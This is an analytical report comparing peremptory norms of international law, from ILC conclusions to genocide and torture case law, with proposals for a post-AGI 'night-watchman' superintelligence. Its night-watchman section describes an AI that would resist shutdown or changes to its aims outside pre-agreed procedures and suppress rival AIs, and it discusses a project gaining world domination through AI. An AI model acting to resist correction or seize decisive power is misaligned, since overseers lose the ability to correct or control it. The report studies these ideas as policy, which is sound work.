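# Peremptory Norms of International Law as a Model for a Post-AGI Enforcer of Prohibitions, and Where the Model Fails

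## Peremptory norms and the proposed enforcer

Peremptory norms, also known as jus cogens (Latin for "compelling law"), are the few rules of international law that no state may set aside, either alone or by agreement with other states. They include the bans on genocide, slavery and torture. Some writers on advanced artificial intelligence have proposed a similarly short list of prohibitions, backed by far more force. An AI system, or a body in command of one, would be able to overpower any government on Earth but would be instructed to use that power only against a few threats, such as invasions, engineered pandemics and rival AI systems of comparable strength. No such enforcer exists, and writing about it is limited to proposals and arguments, whereas international lawyers have had more than half a century to see how a short list of absolute prohibitions works in practice.

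### Rules that states cannot contract out of

International law has no legislature. States make it, mostly through treaties and custom. A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds those that join it. Customary international law arises from what states generally do because they believe the law requires it. Custom binds even states that never signed anything, though a state that objected openly and persistently while the custom was forming can be exempt.

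Most rules of both kinds let states agree to different terms. If the general rule reserves coastal waters to the coastal state, two neighbours can still agree to admit each other's fishing boats, and the agreement then governs between them. Lawyers call this derogation, which means setting a rule aside by agreement, by special arrangement, or by a reservation (a statement by which a state joining a treaty excludes part of it).

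States cannot agree among themselves to set aside a peremptory norm. The standard definition comes from Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty on how treaties work. A norm is peremptory if the "international community of States as a whole" accepts and recognises it as one "from which no derogation is permitted" and which only a later norm of the same character can modify. Under Article 53, a treaty is void if it conflicts with such a norm when states conclude it. If two governments signed a pact to invade a third country and divide its territory, neither could hold the other to it.

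Article 53 defines the term only for the purposes of the Convention. The fullest general treatment is *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022), a set of 23 conclusions with long commentaries from the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law. Conclusion 3 repeats the Vienna definition. Conclusion 2 describes the norms' characteristics: they "reflect and protect fundamental values of the international community", apply universally, and rank above other rules of international law. The Commission derives universality from the ban on derogation, since a rule that nobody can contract out of applies to everyone by default. Even a state that has persistently objected to a norm is bound by it. According to the commentary, the test of whether a norm is peremptory is acceptance by states, not the presence of these characteristics.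 Evidence that a norm protects a fundamental value can support a finding of acceptance but cannot replace one.

The Vienna definition is somewhat circular. A norm allows no derogation because states accept that it allows none, and the definition does not specify which norms those are. Italy once complained at the UN that the definition was tautological, and added that scholars and courts had tried to read more into it, namely a ban on whatever endangers basic human values or the existence of states and peoples. That reading would suit people worried about engineered pandemics very well, but the Commission left it out of the test. It also declined to name the fundamental values, calling the exercise "unnecessary and, indeed, impractical" because values change over time.

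Scholars disagree about how much the values matter. Robert Kolb, an international lawyer whom the commentary cites on both sides, describes the link to fundamental values as by far the predominant theory, but has argued for treating peremptory norms as a legal technique and not as "super norms". If he is right, peremptory status describes how a rule works (nobody can contract out of it) more than how morally important it is. This matters for the comparison with an AI enforcer because a technique for blocking exceptions might be worth copying whichever prohibitions it is applied to, whereas a set of shared values would have to exist before anyone could copy it.

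The annex to the 2022 text contains a list of eight norms:

- the prohibition of aggression;
- the prohibition of genocide;
- the prohibition of crimes against humanity;
- the basic rules of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict);
- the prohibition of racial discrimination and apartheid;
- the prohibition of slavery;
- the prohibition of torture;
- the right of self-determination.

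Under Conclusion 23, the list is not exhaustive, so other peremptory norms may already exist and new ones may emerge. According to the International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (Jus cogens)*, an online history of the project, the list of eight reached the drafting stage in 2019 on the conditions that it go into an annex and contain only norms that the Commission had already referred to as peremptory in earlier work. The annex is therefore closer to a compilation of that work than to a new survey of which norms states regard as peremptory.

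Some governments objected even to this. According to the United Nations record of the debate, one delegate told the UN's legal committee in the same year that any list, "illustrative or otherwise", would carry such authority that it would likely stop states from developing the practice and legal conviction behind other norms. When the work was finished, the Commission asked the General Assembly to take note of the conclusions, attach them to a resolution and commend them to states. The UN General Assembly's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2023) took note of them, and of the range of comments from governments, but did not attach them or commend them to states. Slovakia's representative praised the resolution as proof that the committee could keep consensus among "seemingly irreconcilable views". Mexico's representative said "we have never seen such a watered-down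 resolution", according to the United Nations account of the meeting, and accused a minority of states of abusing consensus.

None of this puts the ban on genocide in doubt. The eight norms bind because states accept them, and the annex only records that. Still, they are the most successful short list of universal prohibitions that exists, and governments would not attach the list to a resolution even though the experts who wrote it only repeated what they had said before.

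### Superintelligence and the singleton

The proposals for a post-AGI enforcer rely on three terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans in general ability, and "post-AGI" means the period after that point. Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work. A singleton, a term coined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005, published 2006) defines it by two powers. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory.

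The concept of a singleton is deliberately broad, covering a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine. Each could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that a world of independent powers may be unable to solve. Bostrom also describes a machine singleton that people would hardly notice in daily life, "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" that guaranteed security and otherwise did not interfere. He thinks it a mistake to assume that a singleton must behave like a large bureaucracy, meddling and expanding its own powers, though he allows that some would. His main worry is that when a singleton goes bad, "a whole civilization goes bad", whereas when a state goes bad, its neighbours survive and can compete with it, take in its emigrants or intervene.

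Bostrom suggests that a moral code could be a singleton if it required its followers to favour one another, if monitoring and enforcement were feasible enough to make joining worthwhile for everyone, and if the code were prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across the world. Peremptory norms are a universal code of sorts, but they fall short of a singleton because enforcement is patchy and eight norms coordinate very little behaviour. The AI proposals would fix the patchy enforcement but deliberately keep the code narrow.

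*AGI and World Government* (2026), a Forethought research note that describes itself as work in progress, sketches one way an enforcer's power could arise. The first project to build AGI decides what instructions the system follows. If AI then improves AI quickly enough, AGI leads to superintelligence before anyone else catches up, and the project gains what Forethought calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. It might automate over 99% of the economy, build an army very fast, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and sabotage rival projects. The project would then be a de facto world government, whatever its founders intended. The argument depends on the speed, scale and concentration of the AI advance, and Forethought concedes that nobody knows how large any of these will be. Other countries might also force the leader to share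 by threatening war or cutting off chip-making supplies. An enforcer with a short mandate is one answer to what a project in that position, or a coalition of governments that saw it coming, ought to do with the power.

### The night-watchman proposal

The most detailed version of that answer is *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a post by an AI alignment researcher who spent a week visiting Forethought to think about what to do with aligned AI. Forethought does not endorse the proposal. The name comes from the night-watchman state, a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft, preserves its own monopoly on force, and does nothing else. The philosopher Robert Nozick popularised the idea. The researcher wants a superintelligence to play that role among countries.

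After writing the post, the researcher learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been thinking about a very similar idea in 2022, under essentially the same name. Commenters pointed to other similar ideas, including a literature on "Nanny AI" and one commenter's own "Guardian AI". Several people seem to have reached the idea independently, which suggests that it is natural but is not evidence about whether it would work.

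The proposal is meant for a world in which several powers, such as the United States and China, are racing towards superintelligence and conflict between them is escalating. People expect to go from humans making most of the important decisions to superintelligence within a year or two, a little slower than in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025. Luckily, researchers have more or less worked out how to make AI systems do what their builders intend. One reader rightly called this last condition "a massive thing to assume", because without it the proposed night watchman would be a very powerful machine with unknown aims.

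Given all that, a leading power or coalition of leading powers builds the system, perhaps as the central part of a treaty between the US and China that averts an all-out race. The major powers first negotiate a text that sets out the system's duties, here called the mandate. The researcher compares it to a model spec, the document in which an AI company describes how its models should behave. The powers then open the training process to one another, so that each can check that the system learned the mandate and that nobody hid a backdoor in the system.

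The system's first duty would be to keep the peace by stopping invasions of sovereign states and catastrophes such as a genocide or the release of an engineered virus. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the attack would fail, and if Russia went ahead, it would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. Preventing such attacks requires surveillance, which the researcher wants to be minimally intrusive. Armies are easy to watch and bioterrorists are harder, but the researcher guesses that even watching bioterrorists is "ultimately not that hard".

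The system would also protect its own position. It would block the training of comparable superintelligences, or audit them to make sure they would not do anything it would try to prevent. It would keep improving itself so that everyone else could be allowed more capable AI. It would resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures the powers had agreed on beforehand.

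The system would also have three duties of a different kind. First, it would stop premature claims to outer space. The researcher thinks that if England had signed a treaty in 1700 giving up Canada in exchange for the rest of the Milky Way, we would rightly ignore it, because its signatories didn't speak for later people or understand what they were trading. Second, the system would prevent other kinds of lock-in, meaning arrangements that nobody can later undo, such as a dictatorship that AI keeps in place permanently. Third, it would prevent "underhanded negotiation tactics" between states, such as extortion.

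The night watchman leaves nearly everything else to states. National police and courts would still handle one-off murders and small disputes. The system would not decide how humanity divides the universe, and it would not stop countries from forming a world government if they did so without coercion. The researcher sees it as a transitional arrangement that gives humanity time to make those decisions, and wants a way to amend or retire it.

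This mandate may be less narrow than it looks. An invasion or an engineered pandemic is usually recognisable when it happens, but deciding whether a government has become a case of locked-in authoritarianism requires judging how that country runs itself, and deciding which bargaining tactics are underhanded requires a theory of fair bargaining. One commenter objected that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, because they use leverage to change what the other side does, and that the extra duties are poison pills that no major power would accept. The objection seems right about getting signatures, and the proposal would be stronger without those duties.

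Another reader raised the opposite objection, asking why anyone who had solved alignment would build only an enforcer of prohibitions when they could build a superintelligence to maximise human flourishing. The answer has to be that the United States and China disagree about what flourishing is, but neither wants a pandemic or a nuclear war.

### Why the comparison attracts

That answer is also the best reason for looking at peremptory norms. States that share no religion, constitution or economic system have accepted that genocide and slavery are prohibited, without first agreeing on what a good society looks like. The International Law Commission listed eight such norms but declined to name the values underlying them. Anyone drafting a mandate for a superintelligence would want to secure agreement on prohibitions in the same way.

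The form of peremptory norms is also attractive, because a short list that applies to everyone is easier to negotiate and to check a machine against than a full code of conduct. The ban on derogation addresses the fear that the strongest parties to such a bargain will write themselves exceptions.

The night-watchman proposal already differs from the legal model on this last point. The researcher grants that China might join only if the mandate explicitly exempted an invasion of Taiwan, and calls this sad but perhaps necessary. Aggression is the first item in the Commission's annex, and a treaty clause that licensed it would be void. Beijing regards Taiwan as its own territory and would deny that an invasion was aggression, so the legal answer is not quite that clear. The post cites the US Constitution as a precedent for such compromises, because its drafters had to bargain over the slave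 trade. Slavery is now in the annex too, which shows that a founding bargain among powerful parties can easily include something that later generations decide no agreement may permit.

The lists also differ in whether they allow additions. The annex does, and lawyers can accept this because recognising a new norm doesn't create a force to enforce it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of international dialogues on AI safety, also describes its list of things that AI systems should not do as non-exhaustive. An open list would be alarming for an enforcer with overwhelming power, since such an enforcer is tolerable mainly because it promises to leave everything else alone.

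No published work seems to compare peremptory norms with an enforcer of this kind. Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) comes near, but it draws lessons from the International Criminal Court for a moratorium on AGI. The legal scholar Nataliya Maroz argues that existing international law, including jus cogens, fully applies to AI, but her claim concerns what the norms already cover, not their use as a model for something new. The comparison is therefore this report's own, without direct support from the literature on either subject.

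### Four differences to test

The first difference is whom the rules bind. The Commission's conclusions address states and, in places, international organisations. A night watchman would have to stop a terrorist cell with a virus, or a company with a large enough data centre, and it would act on them directly instead of holding their government responsible.

The two processes also differ in speed. The International Law Commission put peremptory norms on its programme in 2015 and adopted its final text in 2022. It spent those seven years on how to recognise such norms and created no new ones. The night-watchman proposal assumes that the whole transition to superintelligence would take a year or two, and the powers would have to agree on the enforcer's mandate before it ended.

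Under the 2022 conclusions, any state may invoke another's responsibility for a breach, and all states must cooperate, by lawful means, to end serious breaches. The night watchman would instead give enforcement to a single agent that nobody could resist. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes one intermediate option, a draft treaty against superintelligence that leaves enforcement with states. They would first use sanctions and asset restrictions and, if those failed, narrow cyber or military operations against the facilities concerned.

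The last difference is that the enforcer's mandate would forbid a technology before anyone had built it. The eight norms forbid things that people had already done to one another, often for centuries, and none of them names a machine or a weapon. The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), shows how awkward such a ban is to draft. Its Article I bans superintelligence and also activities that "materially advance" towards it, because nobody can say at what point further progress would produce superintelligence.

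## How a prohibition becomes peremptory, and how long it takes

Nobody enacts peremptory norms, so a court or government that believes one exists must show evidence that it meets both requirements in Conclusions 4 to 9 of the International Law Commission's 2022 text. First, the rule must already belong to general international law, meaning law with equal force for every state. Second, "a very large and representative majority" of states must accept that the rule allows no derogation.

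### From ordinary rule to peremptory norm

Most candidates pass the first step as customary law. Treaties are an awkward basis because they rarely bind every state, but they can contribute to custom. In 1969 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, explained that a treaty can record an existing custom, settle one that is still forming, or lead to enough later practice that a new one develops. The Commission also allowed that treaty provisions or general principles of law might support a peremptory norm directly, though it admitted that there is little practice showing this.

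Many proposed prohibitions fail at the first step, which is to become customary law. In *Buell v. Mitchell* (2001), a US federal appeals court considered whether a peremptory norm forbade the death penalty. Only 61 countries, about 32% of the total, had abolished it completely. The court concluded that abolition was not even a customary rule, so it could not be a peremptory one.

The second step is to determine whether states also believe that no agreement can set the rule aside. Proof that they believe the rule is law does not show this.

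Anything that expresses a state's view can count as evidence of this second kind of acceptance. Conclusion 8 lists public statements, government legal opinions, diplomatic correspondence, constitutional provisions, legislation, national court decisions, treaty provisions and resolutions of international organisations, among other examples. No single item is enough. The weight of a resolution depends on how many states voted for it and how they explained their votes, and the weight of a treaty depends on how many states ratified it and with what reservations.

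In 2012, in a case between Belgium and Senegal, the ICJ ruled that the ban on torture is peremptory. It cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the 1949 Geneva Conventions, the 1966 covenant on civil and political rights and a 1975 General Assembly resolution, along with the facts that almost all states had banned torture in their domestic law and that governments regularly denounced it. Most of this evidence shows that states forbid torture, and only indirectly that they think no treaty could ever permit it. The Court seems to have applied that second requirement rather loosely, though it is hard to imagine a government arguing that the ban is not peremptory.

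Conclusion 9 ranks the decisions of international courts lower as evidence, calling them "subsidiary means" along with the work of expert bodies and scholars. These sources can help a lawyer find acceptance by states but cannot replace it. A national court's ruling can serve as a subsidiary means and may also be evidence of its own state's view.

The Commission did not hold itself to this standard. Völkerrechtsblog's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2021), written about the draft conclusions, objected that the annex compiles the Commission's earlier work and so rests on an expert body's opinions, not on acceptance by states. For the basic rules of the law of armed conflict, the annex relies on the Commission's older articles on state responsibility, which in turn rely on statements by the ICJ. Nobody at any stage collected evidence that states regard those rules as peremptory. The Commission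 had already said that its project was about method and that testing individual norms fell outside it. That is a weak answer, since it could have tested two or three norms properly or published no list at all. The Commission kept the list and the way it had compiled it in the final text.

In 1986 the ICJ in turn quoted the Commission when it discussed the status of the ban on the use of force, which the Commission had called a conspicuous example of a peremptory norm. So a court and an expert body can each cite the other's recognition of a norm while few governments take part. This probably does little harm for the prohibitions in the annex, because the missing evidence would not be hard to find. For a new and disputed prohibition, such as a ban on training superintelligence, it would matter a great deal whether anyone had asked governments for their views.

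### Whose acceptance counts

The Commission's 1966 draft of what became Article 53 described a peremptory norm as one from which no derogation is permitted. At the Vienna conference of 1968 and 1969, governments added the requirement that the norm be accepted by "the international community of States as a whole". The chair of the conference's drafting committee explained that "as a whole" required only a very large majority of states, not all of them.

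The word "representative" is much newer. Park (2022), in *Statement of the Chairperson of the Drafting Committee*, reported that the committee added it in the final round of drafting and that it refers to spread across regions and legal systems. The Commission's commentary also includes cultures. There is no numerical threshold, and the Commission says the assessment should not be a mechanical count. Presumably a majority that left out most of Asia would fail however large it was. But nobody can say in advance how many states are enough, and that would be an odd entry condition for a rule that a machine will enforce.

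The views of companies, charities, scientists and international organisations cannot form part of the acceptance that makes a norm peremptory. They can supply context or help someone assess what states think, and Park gives the International Committee of the Red Cross as an example of a body whose mandate includes that kind of assessment. Canada wanted acceptance by others besides states to count. The Commission had considered dropping the words "of States" in 1982, but decided that, as international law then stood, states establish peremptory norms. That reasoning describes the law more than it defends it. A defence would have to be that governments, unlike companies or research institutes, can at least claim to speak for whole populations.

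Under this rule, the red lines AI scientists have published through IDAIS would count as context at most until governments adopted them. The same would apply to a joint declaration by every AI company in the world, even though those companies know best what they are about to build.

### Why an objector is bound anyway

A persistent objector is exempt from a rule of ordinary custom only while the state keeps objecting, and the rule still forms for everyone else.

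Under Conclusion 14, persistent objectors are not exempt from peremptory norms. A state that had stayed exempt from a customary ban by objecting to it for twenty years would lose that exemption once states as a whole accepted that the ban allows no derogation. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights applied this reasoning in the case of Michael Domingues, which concerned the execution of people for crimes they had committed as minors. In response to a persistent-objector argument, it held that peremptory norms bind the international community "irrespective of protest, recognition or acquiescence".

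The International Law Commission derives the rule from the universality and higher rank of peremptory norms, which is close to deriving it from their definition. A better argument for the rule is that governments have endorsed it, including Iran, Mexico, South Africa and the Nordic countries. There was some dissent, and the Netherlands criticised how the draft conclusions handled persistent objectors.

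A few objecting states cannot prevent a peremptory norm from emerging, but a larger group might, by showing that the majority accepting the norm is not large or representative enough. A government that dislikes a prospective norm therefore has a strong reason to find allies before the second step is complete, because its objections have no legal effect afterwards.

The proposed enforcer would also bind dissenters, but for another reason. A peremptory norm binds the last few holdouts after nearly all other states, across regions and legal systems, have accepted it, so its universality is evidence of broad consent. A night watchman built by the United States and China would also be universal, but it would bind Brazil and Nigeria from its first day because they could not resist it, whether or not they consented.

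### Genocide, from 1944 to 2006

The ban on genocide is a convenient case for timing the process because we know when the word first appeared. Raphael Lemkin, a Polish-Jewish lawyer, published it in 1944.

| Year | Event | Years since 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| 1944 | Lemkin coins the word "genocide" | 0 |
| 1946 | The UN General Assembly declares genocide a crime under international law | 2 |
| 1948 | The General Assembly adopts the Genocide Convention | 4 |
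| 1969 | The Vienna Convention defines peremptory norms | 25 |
| 1999 | The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia calls the ban jus cogens | 55 |
| 2006 | The ICJ expressly recognises the ban as peremptory | 62 |

States adopted the Genocide Convention in 1948, four years after the word "genocide" first appeared in print. The International Court of Justice recognized the prohibition of genocide as peremptory 58 years later, in a case that the Democratic Republic of the Congo brought against Rwanda. In the same judgment, the Court held that it had no jurisdiction to decide the case.

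Sixty-two years is a fair measure of how long the ICJ took to call the ban peremptory, but it overstates how long states took to accept it as such. For the first 25 years, the court had no treaty definition of a peremptory norm to apply. Afterwards it was reluctant to use the term, as the Commission notes. The Yugoslavia tribunal had already written in the *Jelisić* case that there could be "absolutely no doubt" about the customary status of the ban, which it placed on the level of jus cogens. States had probably accepted the ban as peremptory well before that. Nobody can name the year because, unlike a treaty, which enters into force on a set date, a peremptory norm has no procedure that records when acceptance becomes wide enough.

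States moved from a resolution on genocide in 1946 to a convention in 1948 because they had just seen the Holocaust. This precedent is therefore evidence that governments can agree quickly on a new prohibition after millions of deaths, not that they would do so before a disaster. Something similar might happen after a first disaster from a superintelligence or an engineered virus if it were survivable, but the case for an enforcer rests on the fear that it would not be.

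Recognizing the ban on genocide as peremptory sooner would not obviously have saved anyone. When the genocide in Rwanda began in 1994, the Genocide Convention had been in force for more than forty years. Nobody was willing to stop the killing, and an earlier ICJ ruling would not have changed that.

### A peremptory norm by deduction

In 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights tried a much faster route. Its *Advisory Opinion AO-32/25* (2025) declared a peremptory ban on conduct that irreversibly damages the balance of the ecosystems on which life depends. Chile and Colombia had asked the court what human rights law requires of states in the climate emergency. The court adopted the opinion on 29 May 2025 and published it on 3 July, as Celorio's *Advisory Opinion 32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025) records. According to Columbia Law School's *Jus Cogens and the Climate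 Crisis* (2025), no international court had explicitly recognised such a norm before.

The court argued by deduction that the ban on conduct that destroys the planet's habitability must be peremptory. It reasoned that every right protected by international law, including those that peremptory norms already protect, depends on a habitable planet. If the law did not categorically forbid such conduct, it would undermine the conditions under which anyone could enforce those rights. Under the principle of effectiveness, judges are to interpret legal rights and duties so that they achieve their purpose. The court also mentioned the universality of the underlying values and the ban's compatibility with existing law.

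The court has an argument for the first of the Commission's two steps. General principles of law can, at least in theory, be a basis for a peremptory norm, and effectiveness is arguably one of them. The reasoning in the court's official summary omits the second step and cites no vote, treaty or statement in which states accepted this particular ban as one that allows no derogation. A June 2026 comment on Verfassungsblog called the finding the opinion's "most legally audacious" contribution in terms of the sources of law.

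The judges adopted this point by four votes to three, with Nancy Hernández López, Patricia Pérez Goldberg and Humberto Sierra Porto dissenting, according to I·CONnect's *When Climate Reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights*. In *Voto de la Jueza Nancy Hernandez López*, Hernández López (2025) gave her fullest objection to a companion finding, passed by the same margin, that nature itself can hold rights. She agreed with strong environmental protection and called the opinion a historic milestone, but she argued that even an evolving interpretation of a treaty must respect what states consented to when they joined it, and that a change this deep needs an amendment or a new treaty. Her argument is about who can hold rights under the American Convention on Human Rights and not directly about jus cogens, but it would apply at least as strongly there, since the second step consists entirely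 of acceptance by states.

The court's limited reach is another difficulty. According to Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Advisory Opinion AO-32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), the American Convention is in force for 25 of the 35 members of the Organization of American States. The United States and Canada are among the ten that have not ratified it. The court addressed its opinion to all 35 members, but even if they all agreed with the ban, they would make up less than a fifth of the UN's 193 member states, all from one part of the world.

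The finding still has value, because a court can start a process that governments later complete, and a ruling by an international court is at least a subsidiary means of showing that a norm exists. Early use of the opinion has concentrated on parts other than the peremptory ban. Sharing4Good reports one of the first judicial decisions to apply the opinion's standards directly, a ban on mining in the Páramo, a high Andean ecosystem. That ruling rests on protecting ecosystems for their own sake, not on the peremptory ban. Peremptory status depends on acceptance by governments, including many outside the Americas.

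The same court's record suggests that such acceptance can take a long time. In a 2003 opinion on undocumented migrants, it used an earlier form of the 2025 argument, declaring equality before the law to be jus cogens because "the whole legal structure" of public order rests on it. More than two decades later, the Commission's annex lists the ban on racial discrimination and apartheid but not the broader principle of equality before the law. The annex was never meant to be complete, so the omission proves little, but the broader principle has plainly not become a standard example.

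The deduction used for environmental damage would produce too many peremptory norms. It should appeal to people who worry about advanced AI, because it applies equally well to an engineered pandemic or an uncontrolled superintelligence. Extinction would end every right that the existing norms protect, so, by this reasoning, the law must already forbid whatever risks it. But rights also depend on food, functioning courts and the absence of nuclear war, and a judge could derive a peremptory norm from each of these without consulting anyone. States that agree on the value may also disagree about which conduct threatens it. One government may think it must build superintelligence first to survive, while its rival thinks that nobody should build it.

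### AI's pace and diplomacy's

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with 50% reliability, counted as the time they take a skilled human. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. But a correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to a fifth, and in May METR warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. A model that can work alone for longer is also not necessarily more dangerous.

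Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, states negotiate limits on particular weapons. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the treaty's 128 member states agreed to work towards an accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. Over those two years, the length of task that AI can handle would grow about elevenfold if METR's slower trend held, and nearly three-hundredfold on the faster trend. The second figure extrapolates well past what METR can measure, so it is not a sound basis for planning. But even at the slower rate, diplomats in 2028 would be regulating systems quite unlike the ones they were discussing when they started.

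The outcome in Geneva also falls well short of a prohibition. Nearly 100 states wanted a legally binding treaty soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and because the conference works by consensus, a single state can block a proposal. The final text leaves open whether the 2028 rules will be binding. Russia's procedural objections had already forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the talks called the mandate a "concrete result", while campaigners accused the conference of putting the problem off.

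A peremptory norm against such weapons would not need consensus. Nearly 100 of 128 is about three-quarters, and if that support grew and spread, the three opponents could in principle be bound despite their objections. In practice, early objections like theirs can stop a norm from forming. A majority that excludes major arms producers is hard to call representative on a question about weapons. The supporters also have not yet completed the first step, since they are still asking for an ordinary treaty.

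The other diplomatic event that month was broader and vaguer. At a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. dpa-AFX reported his complaint that governments too often "are playing catch-up". According to The Brussels Times, he wants states to establish the framework by next year, with independent oversight. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to pursue it.

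Guterres asked only for talks to begin on a framework for managing risks, which is not a list of prohibitions. Current AI diplomacy would carry little weight under the Commission's test. At the same summit, for example, President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security. Eighteen governments fall far short of a very large majority of states, and the AI leaders would not count at all. Guterres observed that power is moving from states to a small number of companies and people. If he is right, a test that counts only states will more easily establish who agrees than change what gets built.

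### Slow growth against quick drafting

Because the process is slow, an agreement that survives it is unlikely to rest on a misunderstanding or a passing mood. When the ICJ considered torture in 2012, it could cite more than sixty years of instruments and the domestic law of almost every state. Governments had changed many times over those years, often violently, and their successors had kept the ban. Courts had argued about what counts as torture and settled some of the hard cases. Any state that wanted an exception had had decades to say so publicly.

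A prohibition can need decades of practice to become peremptory, which is too slow for a technology that might arrive within a few years. The evidence that states accept a prohibition as peremptory also consists largely of their reactions to things that have already happened. If a harm is final, nobody is left to react or to try again.

A mandate for a night-watchman superintelligence would have the opposite faults, because a few powers would write it in months, possibly during a crisis. It would be ready in time, and its wording could be far more exact than anything custom produces. But it would contain whatever those governments cared about that year, including the exemptions they needed in order to sign. No court would have tested its terms on difficult cases before the machine began to apply them. It would also fail the first step of the Commission's standard, because a treaty between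 two or five powers is not general international law.

As a compromise, the enforcer could start with only old prohibitions, such as those on aggression and genocide, and add newer ones as they mature. It would then begin without a prohibition on rival superintelligences, which has no history of acceptance, but it has to stop such rivals from the beginning or it may not remain the enforcer for long.

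A more promising idea is to establish broad support without waiting for a long record of it. The powers drafting a mandate could put the text to a vote in the UN General Assembly before they activate the enforcer. The Assembly condemned genocide within two years of the word's invention, and a roll-call vote on a draft mandate would show within weeks whether support extended across regions and legal systems. The Commission would rightly not accept a single resolution as proof of a peremptory norm, but a vote would show the drafters which prohibitions most of the world already accepts and which ones only they want.

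The weak point is that states may not vote sincerely. When governments condemned genocide in 1946, no superintelligence was going to act on the result. If two great powers can impose a mandate anyway, a small state might well vote for it in the hope of better treatment, so a count of such votes would reflect fear as much as acceptance.

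## What peremptory status does, and what physical prevention does

When international lawyers call a peremptory norm absolute, they mean that nobody can get valid permission to break it and that a state has no legal excuse for breaking it. States still break these norms. People who propose an AI enforcer could also call its prohibitions absolute, but they would mean that the enforcer physically stops the forbidden act, even if people had agreed to allow it.

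### Void treaties and missing excuses

Suppose two governments sign a treaty that sets fishing quotas and also lets one of them fly bombers through the other's airspace to attack a third country. Under Conclusions 10 and 11 of the International Law Commission's 2022 text, the whole treaty is void from the start, including the fishing quotas, because nobody may remove the airspace clause and keep the rest. Conclusion 12 then requires both governments to undo, as far as possible, whatever they did in reliance on that clause. The commentary treats this as a duty of best efforts, since some consequences are permanent.

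A treaty that was lawful when states signed it but conflicts with a later peremptory norm gets milder treatment. It ends when the new norm emerges, but what the parties did before then generally stays valid. Clauses that don't conflict with the norm can survive if they work without the offending clause, the parties would have signed the treaty without it, and keeping the rest would not be unjust.

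One clause that conflicts with a peremptory norm voids an entire new treaty. If the United States and China struck the bargain behind the night-watchman proposal but expressly exempted a war of aggression from the system's mandate, the whole treaty would be void, including its clauses on pandemics and rival superintelligences. Voiding the treaty would not switch off the system, however. The two powers would have to undo, as far as possible, what the exemption had led to, while the system resisted any change to its aims outside the agreed procedures.

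States cannot use other legal routes to avoid a peremptory norm either. Under Conclusion 13, a state that enters a reservation to a treaty clause stating a peremptory norm is still bound by the norm. The right to education is not peremptory, so a reservation limiting it does not automatically conflict with a peremptory norm. A reservation that denied schooling to one racial group probably would, because the ban on racial discrimination is peremptory. Under Conclusion 14, a practice that conflicts with a peremptory norm cannot become customary law, even if states follow it and believe it to be law, and an existing custom lapses to the extent that it conflicts with a new peremptory norm. Under Conclusion 15, a state's unilateral promise that conflicts with a peremptory norm, such as a public pledge to arm an ally's genocide, creates no obligation.

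Courts have hardly ever had to declare a treaty void for conflicting with a peremptory norm. Some scholars cited in the commentary wonder whether Article 53 of the Vienna Convention has any practical effect. The Commission replies that the rule still stands and is rarely needed because states do not generally make such treaties.

Courts and governments have rarely called a treaty void for conflicting with a peremptory norm, and they have mostly done so in passing. In *Aloeboetoe v. Suriname* (1993), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights considered an old agreement in which the Saramaka, a community in Suriname, had promised the Netherlands that they would capture and return escaped slaves. The court said the agreement would be void if it were a treaty. In late December 1979, when Soviet troops were already in Afghanistan, the US State Department's legal adviser wrote that a treaty between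 the two countries would be void if it really did support the Soviet intervention. The rule that such treaties are void probably has some effect on what governments are willing to put in writing, but it is hard to find an invasion that it prevented.

Peremptory norms also remove excuses. A state can ordinarily avoid responsibility for breaking a rule by showing, for instance, that the injured state consented, or by pleading necessity, which means that the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. Under Conclusion 18, no such defence is available for a breach of a peremptory norm. A state cannot, for example, justify committing genocide as a response to another genocide.

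In *CMS v. Argentina* (2005), an investment tribunal found that no peremptory norm was at stake, so it could not rule out necessity on that ground. In *von Pezold v. Zimbabwe* (2015), by contrast, another investment tribunal relied on an earlier version of the rule in Conclusion 18 and refused to let Zimbabwe plead necessity for discrimination. It described the ban on discrimination as an obligation owed to the international community as a whole, but did not call it peremptory.

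The definitions of the forbidden acts already exclude much of the conduct that excuses would cover, which makes the absence of excuses less harsh. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, and a state that fights in self-defence does not commit aggression. An accused government can therefore argue that its conduct does not meet the definition. A machine that prevented these acts would have to apply the same definitions earlier, when the tanks are still on the border and the government's intent is partly a guess.

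### Three months, then twelve

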